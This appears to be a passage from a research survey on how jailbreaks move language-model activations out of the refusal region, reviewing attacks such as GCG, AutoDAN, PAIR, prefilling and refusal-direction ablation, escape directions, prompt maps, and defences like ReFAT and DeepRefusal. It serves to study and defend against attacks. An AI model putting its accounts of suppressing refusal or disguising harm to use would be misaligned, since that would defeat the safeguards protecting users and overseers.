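Experimenters would learn much more about R from a neighbour graph if they tested its edges. They could take 1,000 activations from refused prompts, place each in the same fixed context, and discard any that no longer cause refusal there. They would then join each remaining activation to its ten nearest neighbours, keeping an edge only if the model refuses at every tested point along it. Testing ten points per edge would take at most 100,000 partial runs of the model if they used the probability of a refusal opener as the label.

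Each group of activations that remain joined would lie in one connected piece of R, unless a region of compliance is thin enough to fit between the tested points. The sample would therefore touch at most as many pieces of R as there are groups. If there were only one group, the sampled refusals would all be connected, even if they formed many clusters in a plot. If there were several, the experimenters could try to join them with the bent paths that worked for image classifiers, starting with the two closest activations in each pair of groups.

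## Where jailbreak prompts land in activation space

A successful jailbreak prompt produces an activation outside the refusal region R, but that activation could lie in several places relative to those of ordinary requests. The three main accounts of where it lies predict different measurements.

| Account | Where the jailbreak lands | What measurements should show |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | among harmless requests, outside both R and the harmful-content region H | a shift towards harmless activations and a weaker harmfulness signal |
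| Unfamiliar territory | far from anything in safety training | a large distance from ordinary requests of both kinds, with different attacks in different places |
| Suppressed refusal | in the gap, inside H but outside R | a strong harmfulness signal with a weak refusal signal |

The accounts can overlap. For example, a prompt can weaken the harmfulness signal without removing it and also be unlike anything in safety training.

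### Shifts towards harmless requests

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) measured how far jailbreaks shift a prompt's activations towards those of harmless requests in three Llama chat models and Gemma 7B. They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the last layer's activation at the last token. They then used principal component analysis to find the plane in which these activations vary most. In that plane, they drew a line from the average harmful prompt to the average harmless one and measured how far along it the jailbreaks lay.

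The table converts their distances into percentages, with 0% at the harmful average and 100% at the harmless average. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are automated attack methods.

| Model | Plain request | GCG failed | GCG succeeded | AutoDAN failed | AutoDAN succeeded | PAIR failed | PAIR succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20% | 50% | 17% | 49% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17% | 53% | 35% | 51% | 55% | 59% |
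| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45% | 48% | 41% | 53% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% | 52% | 23% | 45% | 57% | 55% |

Successful jailbreaks shifted further than failed ones in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was PAIR on Gemma 7B, a model whose activations barely differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The shift also seems to help cause compliance. When the researchers selected prompts for a larger shift, GCG's success rate against Llama 2 13B rose from 26% to 62%.

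On average, though, the successful jailbreaks moved only about half to two-thirds of the way to the harmless average. No single threshold on the line separates success from failure. In Llama 2 7B, failed PAIR prompts averaged 59% of the way, while successful GCG prompts averaged 50%. This may be partly because Lin and colleagues count off-topic replies as failures. A reworded prompt that no longer asks for the harmful content will probably move towards the harmless average and get an answer, but it still counts as a failed attack.

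The plane could also leave out most of a jailbreak's movement, because the researchers chose the plane using only plain prompts. Suppose the harmful average is at (0, 0, 0), the harmless average is at (90, 0, 0) and a jailbreak is at (45, 0, 200). In the plane of the first two coordinates, the jailbreak appears halfway between the averages, but it is more than 200 units from each. The measured shifts therefore fit both the unfamiliar-territory account and the disguise account.

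### What different jailbreaks have in common

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) applied 24 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in Vicuna 13B. They recorded how each jailbreak changed the activation at the last token of the instruction, and found that these changes clustered by type. For each type, they averaged the changes at layer 20 of 40 to get a "jailbreak vector".

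Most pairs of vectors from the 12 most effective jailbreak types had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. As with the refusal categories studied by Joad and colleagues, this could be just because all the vectors start from the same average, here the average of the plain requests.

Steering gives better evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it replied. When the vector came from a different type of jailbreak, an average of 3% still succeeded, compared with 79% with a random vector of the same length.

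Translating a prompt into Italian rarely works as a jailbreak, but a control vector for that translation still reduced jailbreak success to 38%. Part of the effect may therefore come from undoing any change to the usual wording, and the rest from something more specific to jailbreaks.

Ball and colleagues also computed a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. Harmful questions without a jailbreak had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with this vector, and successful jailbreaks had significantly lower values. The reduction varied by jailbreak type, so the researchers suspect that more than one mechanism is involved. In the published version, Ball and colleagues (2026) conclude that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful the model perceives a prompt to be.

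An activation's cosine with the harmfulness vector can fall even if its component along that vector stays the same. For example, if a jailbreak adds a vector as long as the original activation and perpendicular to both the activation and the harmfulness vector, the cosine falls from 0.55 to 0.39. The extra text in a jailbreak could easily add such a vector.

### Activations outside the harmful cloud

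Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argue that jailbreaks move a prompt's activations out of a closed region around harmful activations, not across a flat boundary. They recorded Vicuna 7B's activations at the last input token for 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful prompts and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attack methods. In two-dimensional plots, the jailbreaks formed distinct regions that overlapped little with the harmful prompts. These regions moved closer to the harmless prompts in the middle layers and partly overlapped the harmful ones in the later layers.

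Plots like these depend heavily on the sample. With 60 prompts of each kind, jailbreaks at layer 14 appeared between the harmful and harmless prompts, as an earlier study had reported, but with 500 of each kind they appeared on the harmful side. Topic and format may also explain some of the separation, because the jailbreaks all came from one collection of requests, the harmless prompts from another, and the harmful prompts from several.

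To look for a boundary, Gao and colleagues moved the activations of harmful prompts a distance r in a random direction û:

a′ = a + rû

The model refused more than 99% of the prompts when the distance r was 0, and fewer as r increased. The sharpest drop came between r = 10 and r = 20 at the first layer, and at larger values of r in later layers.

The drop alone doesn't show that the boundary is closed. If R were a half-space, at least half of all directions would keep an activation inside R no matter how far it moved. A refusal rate well below one half would be evidence that R ends in most directions, but only if the model was giving coherent answers. Gao and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases, so they would have counted gibberish as not refusing.

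For one harmful request, the model refused at r = 5, answered at r = 30, refused at r = 80 and answered at r = 100. If these shifts were all in the same direction, R would contain at least two separate stretches of the line along that direction, so it couldn't be convex, though it could still be connected. If each shift used a new random direction, the pattern wouldn't tell us whether R is convex. The reply at r = 80 began in the middle of a sentence, so the model may already have been partly broken.

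The researchers also measured an "inclusion ratio", the share of jailbreaks that fall inside a ball just large enough to contain 80% of the harmful activations. For the attack types they report, the ratio was below 40%.

The other jailbreaks could still have been nearby. Suppose harmful activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, where two random points are typically about 90 apart. If a ball around the center contains 80% of the points, moving every point by 10 in the same direction would leave only about 40% inside it. Real activations don't follow this distribution, but they also have many dimensions in which small differences can add up.

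The ball also differs from R. It leaves out a fifth of the harmful prompts, although the model refuses those too. Gao and colleagues' defence squeezes the coordinates of activations towards their averages for harmful prompts, which brought every jailbreak into the ball. Vicuna 7B then refused all the GCG prompts in one test, up from 4%, but only 44% of the AutoDAN prompts, up from 6%. It didn't refuse the other 56% even though they were inside the ball, possibly because later layers can get information from the rest of the prompt through attention.

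### Harmful but not refused

Testing whether jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal requires a measure of harmfulness that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues measure harmfulness from activations at the end of the instruction, and refusal from activations at the end of the chat template. Some jailbreaks weaken only the refusal signal.

Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. The directions come from different tokens, so some of the difference may be due to token position.

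The reply inversion task described earlier gives better evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, and it also works on harmful instructions. The model normally answers "Certainly" to these, and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No". Adding the refusal direction also produces "No", even though a model that refuses a request usually also judges it harmful.

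The harmfulness and refusal signals also respond differently to training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. The refusal region R can therefore shrink a great deal while the harmful-content region H stays roughly the same.

Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal as a classifier. In Qwen2, it detected 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Most of these jailbreaks therefore seem to lie inside H but outside R. The other 25% may have been disguised well enough to fall outside H, or the classifier may have missed them. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do, so a single harmfulness direction could miss some kinds of harmful request.

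These findings are compatible with Ball and colleagues' results, because a weakened harmfulness signal can still be strong enough to mark a request as harmful. Many jailbreaks may weaken both the harmfulness and refusal signals. *HARC* reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the reply begins. *JailbreakLens* (2024), a study of five models and seven attack strategies, found that changes in how strongly a model appears to represent a prompt as harmful correlate strongly with changes in the activity of key circuits, the groups of components that contribute most to the vulnerability.

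### Causes of individual jailbreaks

Averages can hide differences between jailbreaks, so Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for the cause of each success separately. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak of the same request that it answers. It then edits the jailbreak's activations until the model refuses:

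1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the original request, repeating or skipping the original's tokens if the lengths differ.
2. At one layer, consider replacing the jailbreak activation's component along a single sparse-autoencoder feature with the original's component.
3. Use gradients to estimate which replacement, across all tokens and features, would bring the prediction for the first word of the reply closest to the original's.
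4. Make that replacement, recalculate the estimates and repeat.

In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight replacements on average restored refusal in the early layers, and from layer 7 the method succeeded in every case tested. In Gemma 3 27B, about nine replacements were enough, but only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods, which apply the same edits at every token and don't recalculate after each edit, usually failed even after 20. An attempt counted as a success if the first token matched the original refusal, so the rest of the reply may not always be a refusal.

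In Llama's early layers, most of the useful edits were at tokens in the request. In the middle layers, more of them were at template tokens. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding about where the model represents harmfulness and refusal.

One AutoDAN jailbreak needed two edits at layer 11. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened one that responds to harmless requests about code. The jailbreak apparently worked partly by hiding the harm and partly by making the request look like something else. At layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five edits, and the last one strengthened a feature that mostly responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted that feature.

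A jailbreak that needs few edits may still be far from R, since each replacement can be large. The edits also change several tokens, so they move through the larger space of all the tokens' activations combined. They trace a path from compliance into refusal but don't show whether two refusals are connected.

### Refusal-escape directions

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) give a mathematical version of the suppressed-refusal account. They ask whether a small change to a harmful prompt can make the model more likely to answer without changing how it interprets the request.

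Let X be the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and suppose that X can vary continuously. Choose a direction in the final activations that represents answering instead of refusing, and let g be the gradient of the signal along that direction. In other words, g is the change to X that increases the answer signal fastest. Let U be the space of changes to X that affect the model's interpretation of the request as harmful. The refusal-escape direction is

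e = g − P_U g

where P_U g is the part of g that lies in U. A small step εe raises the answer signal by about ε|e|² and, to a first approximation, leaves the harmful interpretation unchanged. If e is zero, no small change that preserves the interpretation affects the answer signal to first order.

For example, suppose the input has two coordinates, x and y, the model's harmfulness signal is x, and the model refuses when x − y > 0. The answer signal is y − x, so g = (−1, 1). Only x affects harmfulness, so U is the horizontal direction and e = (0, 1). Moving straight up from (2, 0) to (2, 3) takes the model from refusing to answering, while the harmfulness signal stays at 2.

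In this example, the refusal and compliance regions are both half-planes, and the jailbreak moves the activation continuously from one to the other without entering a separate pocket of compliance. Refusal-escape directions require only that the boundary depend on something besides harmfulness. Their existence is therefore not evidence of separate pockets, though it doesn't rule them out elsewhere.

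### Where escape directions come from

Chen, Liu and Cao trace e back through the model. At step t, they split the gradient of the answer signal into a part related to harmfulness, aₜ, and a remainder, rₜ. If Jₜ is the matrix that describes how small changes pass through that step, then

rₜ = bₜ + Jₜᵀrₜ₊₁

where bₜ is the part of Jₜᵀaₜ₊₁ that falls outside the harmfulness-related directions. They call bₜ "leakage", because sensitivity that was related to harmfulness at the later step has become unrelated to it at the earlier one.

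Applying this formula at every step gives e = r₀ as the sum of the leakages from all steps, carried back to the input, plus a "terminal source" from the final remainder. The terminal source comes from the part of the answer-versus-refusal direction that lies outside the harmfulness-related directions in the final activations. For a transformer, the leakages can be divided further among normalisation, attention, MLPs and residual addition.

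The decomposition is exact, but it would be exact for any differentiable network. It therefore doesn't show that e is different from zero.

Chen, Liu and Cao prove that removing every escape direction could conflict with answering harmless requests. The contributions from normalisation, residual addition and the terminal source each disappear throughout a region only under special conditions. Otherwise, removing every escape direction requires attention and the MLPs to cancel those contributions for harmful inputs while still doing what is needed to answer harmless ones.

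The proof relies on a property of real-analytic functions, which are very smooth. If two of them are equal throughout a small open region, they are equal throughout any connected region containing it on which both are defined. Exactly cancelling the escape directions near harmful inputs therefore also fixes what attention and the MLPs do near harmless inputs. If good answers there require something different, no choice of weights can achieve both exact cancellation and good answers.

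Several assumptions limit this result:

- The harmful and harmless inputs lie in one connected region where all the relevant functions are analytic.
- A well-defined space U describes which small changes affect the model's interpretation of harm.
- The behaviour needed near harmful inputs really is incompatible with the behaviour needed near harmless ones. Chen, Liu and Cao don't prove this for any actual model.

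The theorem also covers only exact cancellation. The function 1/(1 + e^(−20x)) is analytic, yet it is below 10^(−8) for all x < −1 and almost 1 for all x > 1. A model might similarly reduce its escape directions almost to zero near harmful inputs and behave normally elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice.

A non-zero escape direction doesn't guarantee a jailbreak either. If the refusal score is 10 and moving along e reduces it by only 0.001 per unit, an attacker would have to move 10,000 units to reach the boundary. The harmful interpretation might change over that distance, and there might be no real prompt with embeddings near the end of the path.

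### Testing escape directions on real jailbreaks

Chen, Liu and Cao compared refused requests with successful jailbreaks of the same requests, using five models, five attack methods and 100 pairs for each combination. They padded the prompts to equal length with zero vectors, then moved in a straight line from the refused request's embeddings to the jailbreak's. In a substantial share of cases, the model first gave a harmful answer in the first half of the line, and in many it did so within the first 5%.

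Many jailbreaks are therefore close to the boundary in a practical sense, because only a small part of the change is needed to cross it. But the intermediate points are not real prompts, so making 5% of the edits to the text wouldn't necessarily work.

The escape direction accounted for nearly all the local change in the answer signal. The terminal source contributed most consistently, which suggests that the jailbreak prompts affected refusal through something other than harmfulness.

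This result depends heavily on how the researchers chose U. They assumed, without measuring harmfulness separately, that the entire gradient g for the original request was related to harmfulness, so U contained only that direction and e was zero. After padding, U had no component at the new token positions. Any effect of the new tokens on refusal therefore counted as an escape direction, even if those tokens made the request look harmless.

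The experiment shows that added tokens can strongly affect whether the model answers or refuses, but not whether they suppress refusal or disguise the request's harmfulness. A better test would define U with an independent harmfulness probe, such as the one Zhao and colleagues use at the end of the instruction. Chen, Liu and Cao suggest using independent probes and comparing successful jailbreaks with failed attacks and harmless edits.

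### Which account fits which jailbreaks

Persuasion is the clearest case of suppressed refusal, because the harmfulness classifier still labelled three-quarters of the successful persuasion prompts in Qwen2 as harmful. PAIR best fits disguise, because its prompts moved furthest towards the harmless average in all four models, although even the successful ones were usually well short of it.

The evidence for AutoDAN is mixed. Its prompts moved about halfway towards the harmless average, and in the case that Kumar and Ahuja examined, the harmful feature was weaker and the harmless one was stronger. The model still didn't refuse many AutoDAN prompts after their activations had moved into the harmful ball, so other tokens probably matter too.

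GCG prompts also moved about halfway, which could mean either that they disguised the harmful request or that they suppressed refusal. Lin and colleagues measured activations only at the last token, so their results don't show whether the model still represented the request as harmful at the end of the instruction.

The unfamiliar-territory account has the weakest direct support. It resembles an explanation that Ball and colleagues attribute to Wei and colleagues, in which safety training does not extend to everything a model learned in pretraining. Jailbreaks that use unusual formats are the most likely to fit this account. But none of these studies measured how far jailbreaks are from the safety training data, and distance from ordinary harmful prompts is not the same measure. Gao and colleagues' main example, Vicuna 7B, is particularly unsuitable for testing the account because it had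 no dedicated safety training.

### What clusters of jailbreaks say about R

Different types of jailbreak form different clusters, but the model complies with the prompts in these clusters, so they don't show that R has several pieces. In the example where the model refuses when x > y, one cluster of jailbreaks could be around (2, 5) and another around (10, 15). Both would lie in the same compliance region, and R would still be a half-plane.

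Shared wording could also explain the clusters, as with the sub-clusters of ordinary prompts, because the prompts in each of Ball and colleagues' groups all have the same kind of change.

Jailbreak vectors work across jailbreak types, which fits a simple boundary better than unrelated pockets. As in the half-space example for the eleven refusal categories, each type's vector could combine a shared part that crosses the boundary with a part specific to that type. Subtracting any type's vector would then restore refusal. The experiment doesn't establish that R is a half-space, because it tests only a few points and each prompt has its own context.

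Chen, Liu and Cao's lines could provide a more direct test if researchers recorded every change between refusal and compliance, not just the first harmful answer. If the model refused, answered and then refused again along one line, its refusal region in embedding space couldn't be convex. They could then search for a bent path that joins the two stretches of refusal without leaving the refusal region, much as researchers have done with image classifiers.

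## Maps of which prompts a model refuses

Researchers can also map a model's behaviour over prompts without looking at its activations. They choose a few properties of a prompt as axes and mark where the model gives harmful replies. This works even for closed models, whose activations outsiders can't read. The unsafe areas on these maps can look like one piece or many fragments, but they don't necessarily correspond to pieces of activation space.

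Some earlier maps sort prompts or topics into categories instead of placing them on scales. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) sorts attack prompts into a grid by features such as risk type and attack style. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) lists the topics a model refuses to discuss and groups similar ones. These categories have no natural order, so we can't ask whether the refusals on such a map are connected.

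### The Manifold of Failure maps

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, score each prompt from 0 to 1 on two properties: how indirectly it asks, and how much authority it claims. GPT-5-Mini assigns the scores. A 25 by 25 grid divides the resulting square into 625 cells, and a search method called MAP-Elites fills them. Starting from 100 prompts, it repeats these steps 15,000 times:

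1. Pick a stored prompt at random and alter it.
2. Score the new prompt on the two axes to find its cell.
3. Send the prompt to the target model and have two judge models rate the reply for ten kinds of harm. The highest rating is the prompt's harm score.
4. Store the prompt if its cell is empty or if it has a higher harm score than the prompt already there.

A cell counts as unsafe if its stored prompt has a harm score above 0.5.

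| Model | Filled cells | Unsafe cells | Mean harm score | Highest harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Munshi and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B's map as a single massive "attraction basin", meaning a patch of neighbouring unsafe cells, not a basin in activation space. In GPT-OSS-20B's map, safe and unsafe cells form a fragmented pattern, and small changes in the two scores can move a prompt between them.

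GPT-5-Mini's result depends heavily on the threshold. Its highest score was exactly 0.50 and its mean was 0.47, so at least 70% of its filled cells would have counted as unsafe at a threshold of 0.4. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller run with a threshold of 0.30, in which 7 of the 14 filled cells were unsafe.

### The theorem on continuous defences

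Munshi and colleagues also argue that a defence which rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't erase these unsafe areas if it is continuous. They rely on a theorem by Bhatt and colleagues. Let f(x) be the harm score of prompt x, let τ be the threshold, and call x safe if f(x) < τ. The defence D replaces x with D(x). The theorem assumes that

- the space of prompts is connected, and any two different points in it have neighbourhoods that don't overlap
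- f is continuous, with some prompts below τ and some above
- D is continuous
- D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

Then D also leaves unchanged some prompt z whose score is exactly τ, so it can't bring every prompt below the threshold.

The safe set is open because f is continuous. It is neither empty nor the whole space, so in a connected space it can't also be closed. Some point z outside the safe set therefore has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, and f(z) = τ by continuity. Since D is continuous and leaves those nearby safe prompts unchanged, it leaves z unchanged too.

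Bhatt and colleagues show that dropping any one of three assumptions lets a defence D succeed. If the space contains only one safe and one unsafe prompt, it isn't connected, and D can send both to the safe one. If D doesn't have to be continuous, it can replace every unsafe prompt with the same safe prompt. If D can change safe prompts, it can replace everything with one safe prompt, though the model would then be useless. The theorem doesn't cover safety training, filters on the model's output, or classifiers that reject prompts.

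The conclusion is weak even when all the assumptions hold. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, with score f(x) = x and threshold τ = ½. Let the defence be D(x) = x up to ½ and D(x) = 1 − x above it. This defence is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and makes every prompt with a score above ½ safe, leaving only x = ½ exactly at the threshold.

A stronger version guarantees that a prompt stays above the threshold if

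f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)·|x − z|

Here K is the largest factor by which D can stretch distances, ℓ is the largest change in score per unit of distance that D moves a prompt, and L is the fastest rate at which f changes anywhere. If D moves some prompt in the direction where f changes fastest, ℓ can equal L. No prompt then meets the condition, because f(x) can't exceed τ + L·|x − z|. This happens with the defence in the example.

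Munshi and colleagues tested a related bound on Llama-3-8B with three defences and found no violations:

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK·(distance from x to the safe set)

With the paper's estimates of L and K, the right-hand side of the bound is negative for any prompt more than 0.006 from the safe set, which is less than a sixth of a cell's width. Harm scores can't be negative, so almost no result could have violated the bound. The maps are more informative. Of the cells that were unsafe without a defence, 76.5% stayed unsafe with a filter for unusual text, 70.0% with a paraphraser and 27.3% with a rewriter that applies written principles. Some of the others became safe, and some ended up empty.

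The theorem requires the whole space of prompts to be connected, but not its safe or unsafe part, so it doesn't show whether either part is connected. It also doesn't apply directly to real prompts, because they are countable and so don't form a connected space. It does apply to activation space. For example, a defence could move every activation outside a convex safe set to the nearest point of that set. This edit is continuous and leaves safe activations unchanged, but it moves all the others onto the set's boundary.

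Another result limits how small an unsafe fragment can be. If f(p) is above τ and f changes by at most L per unit of distance, every point within (f(p) − τ)/L of p is also unsafe. The fragment around p is therefore at least 2(f(p) − τ)/L across. In Bhatt and colleagues' map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the differences between cells imply that L is at least 23.6. For a prompt with the maximum score of 1, the guaranteed minimum width is then at most about 0.04, the width of one cell. The bound therefore can't rule out fragments too small for the map to show.

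### Barriers between safe and unsafe replies

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, presents a statistical model of attacks that repeatedly disturb a harmful prompt at random until one version gets an unsafe reply. In this model, the probability that a reply is unsafe is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

with a maximum of 1. The barrier α belongs to the original prompt, η is an extra barrier that varies with each disturbance, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the language model picks its next token.

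Biroli fitted these quantities to Qwen2.5-7B before and after alignment training. The average α rose about 3.8-fold, from 0.56 to 2.14. The typical size of η rose much more, from about 0.13 to 8. Averaging the success rate over disturbances gives a combined barrier, which rose from 0.72 to 4.40. For a typical prompt, the chance of an unsafe reply therefore fell from about 49% to 1.2%. The balance between the two barriers after training varies by model. Gemma 2 9B relies mainly on α, and Llama 3.1 8B mainly on η.

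These barriers are logarithms of probabilities, so they don't have to correspond to walls in activation space. An unsafe reply with a probability of 1.2% has a "barrier" of about 4.4, even if the model samples all its replies from a single activation.

Biroli assumes that safe and unsafe replies occupy two basins, then checks this in Qwen2.5-3B's activations. The replies do form two groups along one direction, but that direction was fitted to separate the judge's labels, and the groups contain replies, not prompts. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plots 1,024 replies to each of three prompts. Safe and unsafe replies form clear clusters for two of the prompts but overlap for the third.

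Most of Biroli's disturbances were random noise added to the vectors that enter the first layer, so they don't correspond to real text. Random changes to the prompt's characters fitted the same formula with different numbers, but Biroli didn't test paraphrases. The judge was also unreliable, since a blind check found that only 14% of the Qwen2.5-3B replies it flagged were harmful. A stricter judge gave much higher barriers, so the comparison before and after training is more useful than the barriers' absolute values.

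### Why prompt maps say little about activation space

Separate regions of activations can overlap on a map with two axes, as they can in a PCA plot. For example, if unsafe replies come from two balls of radius 1, centred at (0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, −5), a map of the first two coordinates shows a single disc. So Llama-3-8B's solid unsafe area could come from one region of activations or from many.

MAP-Elites has produced this kind of overlap before. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) used it to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk, and mapped them by how long each foot touched the ground. The control settings that filled the map seemed to form several separate clusters.

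The two axes of Munshi and colleagues' map also leave out the content of the request, which can matter more than its wording. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested 25 variants of each of about 65 prompts refused by each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The models refused about 95% of the variants. No variant requesting malware code got even a partial answer, but 16% of those requesting ransomware text got at least a partial answer from GPT-4o, and 24% did from GPT-4.1. The style of rewording had a much smaller effect. The map could put a request for malware code and a request for ransomware text in the same cell.

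The failures in Heverin's results are also uneven. If they were spread at random, about 70% of the original prompts would have had at least one successful variant, but only about 30% did. Some refused prompts therefore seem much closer to compliance than others, though closeness to a boundary isn't evidence of separate regions.

Keeping the worst result in each cell makes the unsafe area look larger. A cell is marked unsafe if the search finds one harmful reply there, even if the model refuses every other prompt. The 15,000 steps on Llama-3-8B amount to about 38 prompts per filled cell. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of a harmful reply, about 86% of the cells would be marked unsafe. A map of the same model that kept the safest result in each cell could look almost entirely safe.

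Some of the worst results may also be due to chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models the same harmful prompts with five random seeds each. At a temperature of 0.7, the setting Munshi and colleagues used, the judge's verdict changed between seeds for 11% to 20% of prompts. The verdicts included partial compliance, so not every change was from refusal to a full answer. Even so, a cell could stay marked unsafe because of one reply that the model would rarely repeat.

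Empty cells can cause the opposite problem by making one region look like several. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), which introduced MAP-Elites in detail, gives two reasons why a cell may stay empty: nothing can fill it, or the search failed to find something that does. Both may apply to GPT-OSS-20B, whose MAP-Elites map has 398 empty cells. The attack method PAIR filled 395 cells for the same model, so at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty can contain prompts.

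PAIR found only 73 unsafe cells, half as many as MAP-Elites, and GCG filled 217 cells without finding any. The map therefore depends on the search as well as the model. (At least one figure in this comparison must be wrong, because it lists 173 unsafe cells for GCG on Llama-3-8B, where GCG filled only 45.)

The axes also add errors because a language model, GPT-5-Mini, assigns the scores. Each cell is 0.04 wide, so a scoring error of that size moves a prompt into the next cell. If GPT-5-Mini used only multiples of 0.05, four of the 25 rows and four of the 25 columns would stay empty, which could make a solid area look like separate blocks. A tendency toward round numbers might also contribute to the horizontal bands in all three maps, which Munshi and colleagues attribute to how the target models respond to claims of authority.

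Separate patches on a map could also come from one connected region of activation space, because this projection, unlike PCA, isn't necessarily continuous. GPT-5-Mini scores prompts from their text, without using the target model's activations, so two prompts with very similar activations can get very different scores.

The choice of axes can also affect how fragmented a map looks. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups failures by their embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and describes Llama-3.1-8B's failures as highly fragmented. In Munshi and colleagues' map, an earlier version of that model, Llama-3-8B, has a nearly solid unsafe area. The models themselves may differ, but the change of axes alone could explain the contrast.

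## Whether training against one gap closes the others

Retraining can indirectly test whether different jailbreaks use the same gap. Researchers simulate one way of escaping refusal, train the model to refuse anyway, and then try attacks that the training left out. The protection should carry over to those attacks if all jailbreaks go through one gap, whereas most gaps should stay open if there are many separate ones.

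Whether training on one failure fixes another doesn't prove whether the two belong to the same connected gap. Suppose an activation is a single number h, harmful requests produce activations between −3 and 3, and the model refuses when |h| < 2. The gap, where the model fails to refuse harmful requests, has two separate pieces, from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3. If training on failures near 2.5 moves the threshold from 2 to 3, both pieces close. Now suppose the model refuses when h < 0 instead, so the gap is a single piece from 0 to 3. If training on failures near 0.5 repairs only the activations below 1, the rest of the gap stays open.

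In the first case, moving the threshold to 5 would also close both pieces, but the model would then refuse harmless requests with |h| between 3 and 5. Therefore, a rise in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a sign that training has enlarged the refusal region R in general.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) were the first to test the single-gap idea, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They found that four kinds of jailbreak shift activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the coordinate along that direction to its average for plain harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is weaker evidence for a single gap than it seems, because adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse almost anything.

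ReFAT trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing from its activations. The training data are 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 harmless ones that sound dangerous. For a random share of the harmful examples, ReFAT removes the direction at every layer, so the model has to recognise harm from other features. It recomputes the direction every four steps because training keeps changing the activation space. During testing, the activations are left alone unless the attack is ablation.

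The table shows attack success before and after training. The last row gives the share of the XSTest benchmark's harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
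| Handwritten jailbreaks | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |
| XSTest requests answered | 97.2% → 97.6% | 92.4% → 88.4% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

Refusal training on the same data without ablation hardly helped against GCG, which still succeeded 28.3%, 57.5% and 54.7% of the time. Most of the protection against GCG therefore came from the ablation. Against handwritten jailbreaks on Gemma, ordinary refusal training did as well as ReFAT.

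These results suggest that the attacks share at least part of a gap, but some attacks still worked. In several of the successful GCG attacks, Llama answered in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied instructions, since they computed theirs from instructions in a very different style.

### Two simulated failures that protect against different attacks

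*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, a method that removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. Each layer has a 50% chance of selection, as does each token within a selected layer, so a given activation loses its refusal component about a quarter of the time. The researchers also train the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, to prepare it for prefilling attacks, which supply the start of the reply.

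Each part was tested separately on Llama 3 8B. The training did not include CodeAttack, which presents a request as a programming task. All figures are attack success rates.

| Training | Prefilling | Refusal direction ablated | CodeAttack | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.8% | 92.5% | 87.1% | 24% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% | 62% |
| Harmful openings only | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% | 50% |
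| Random ablation only | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 50% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |

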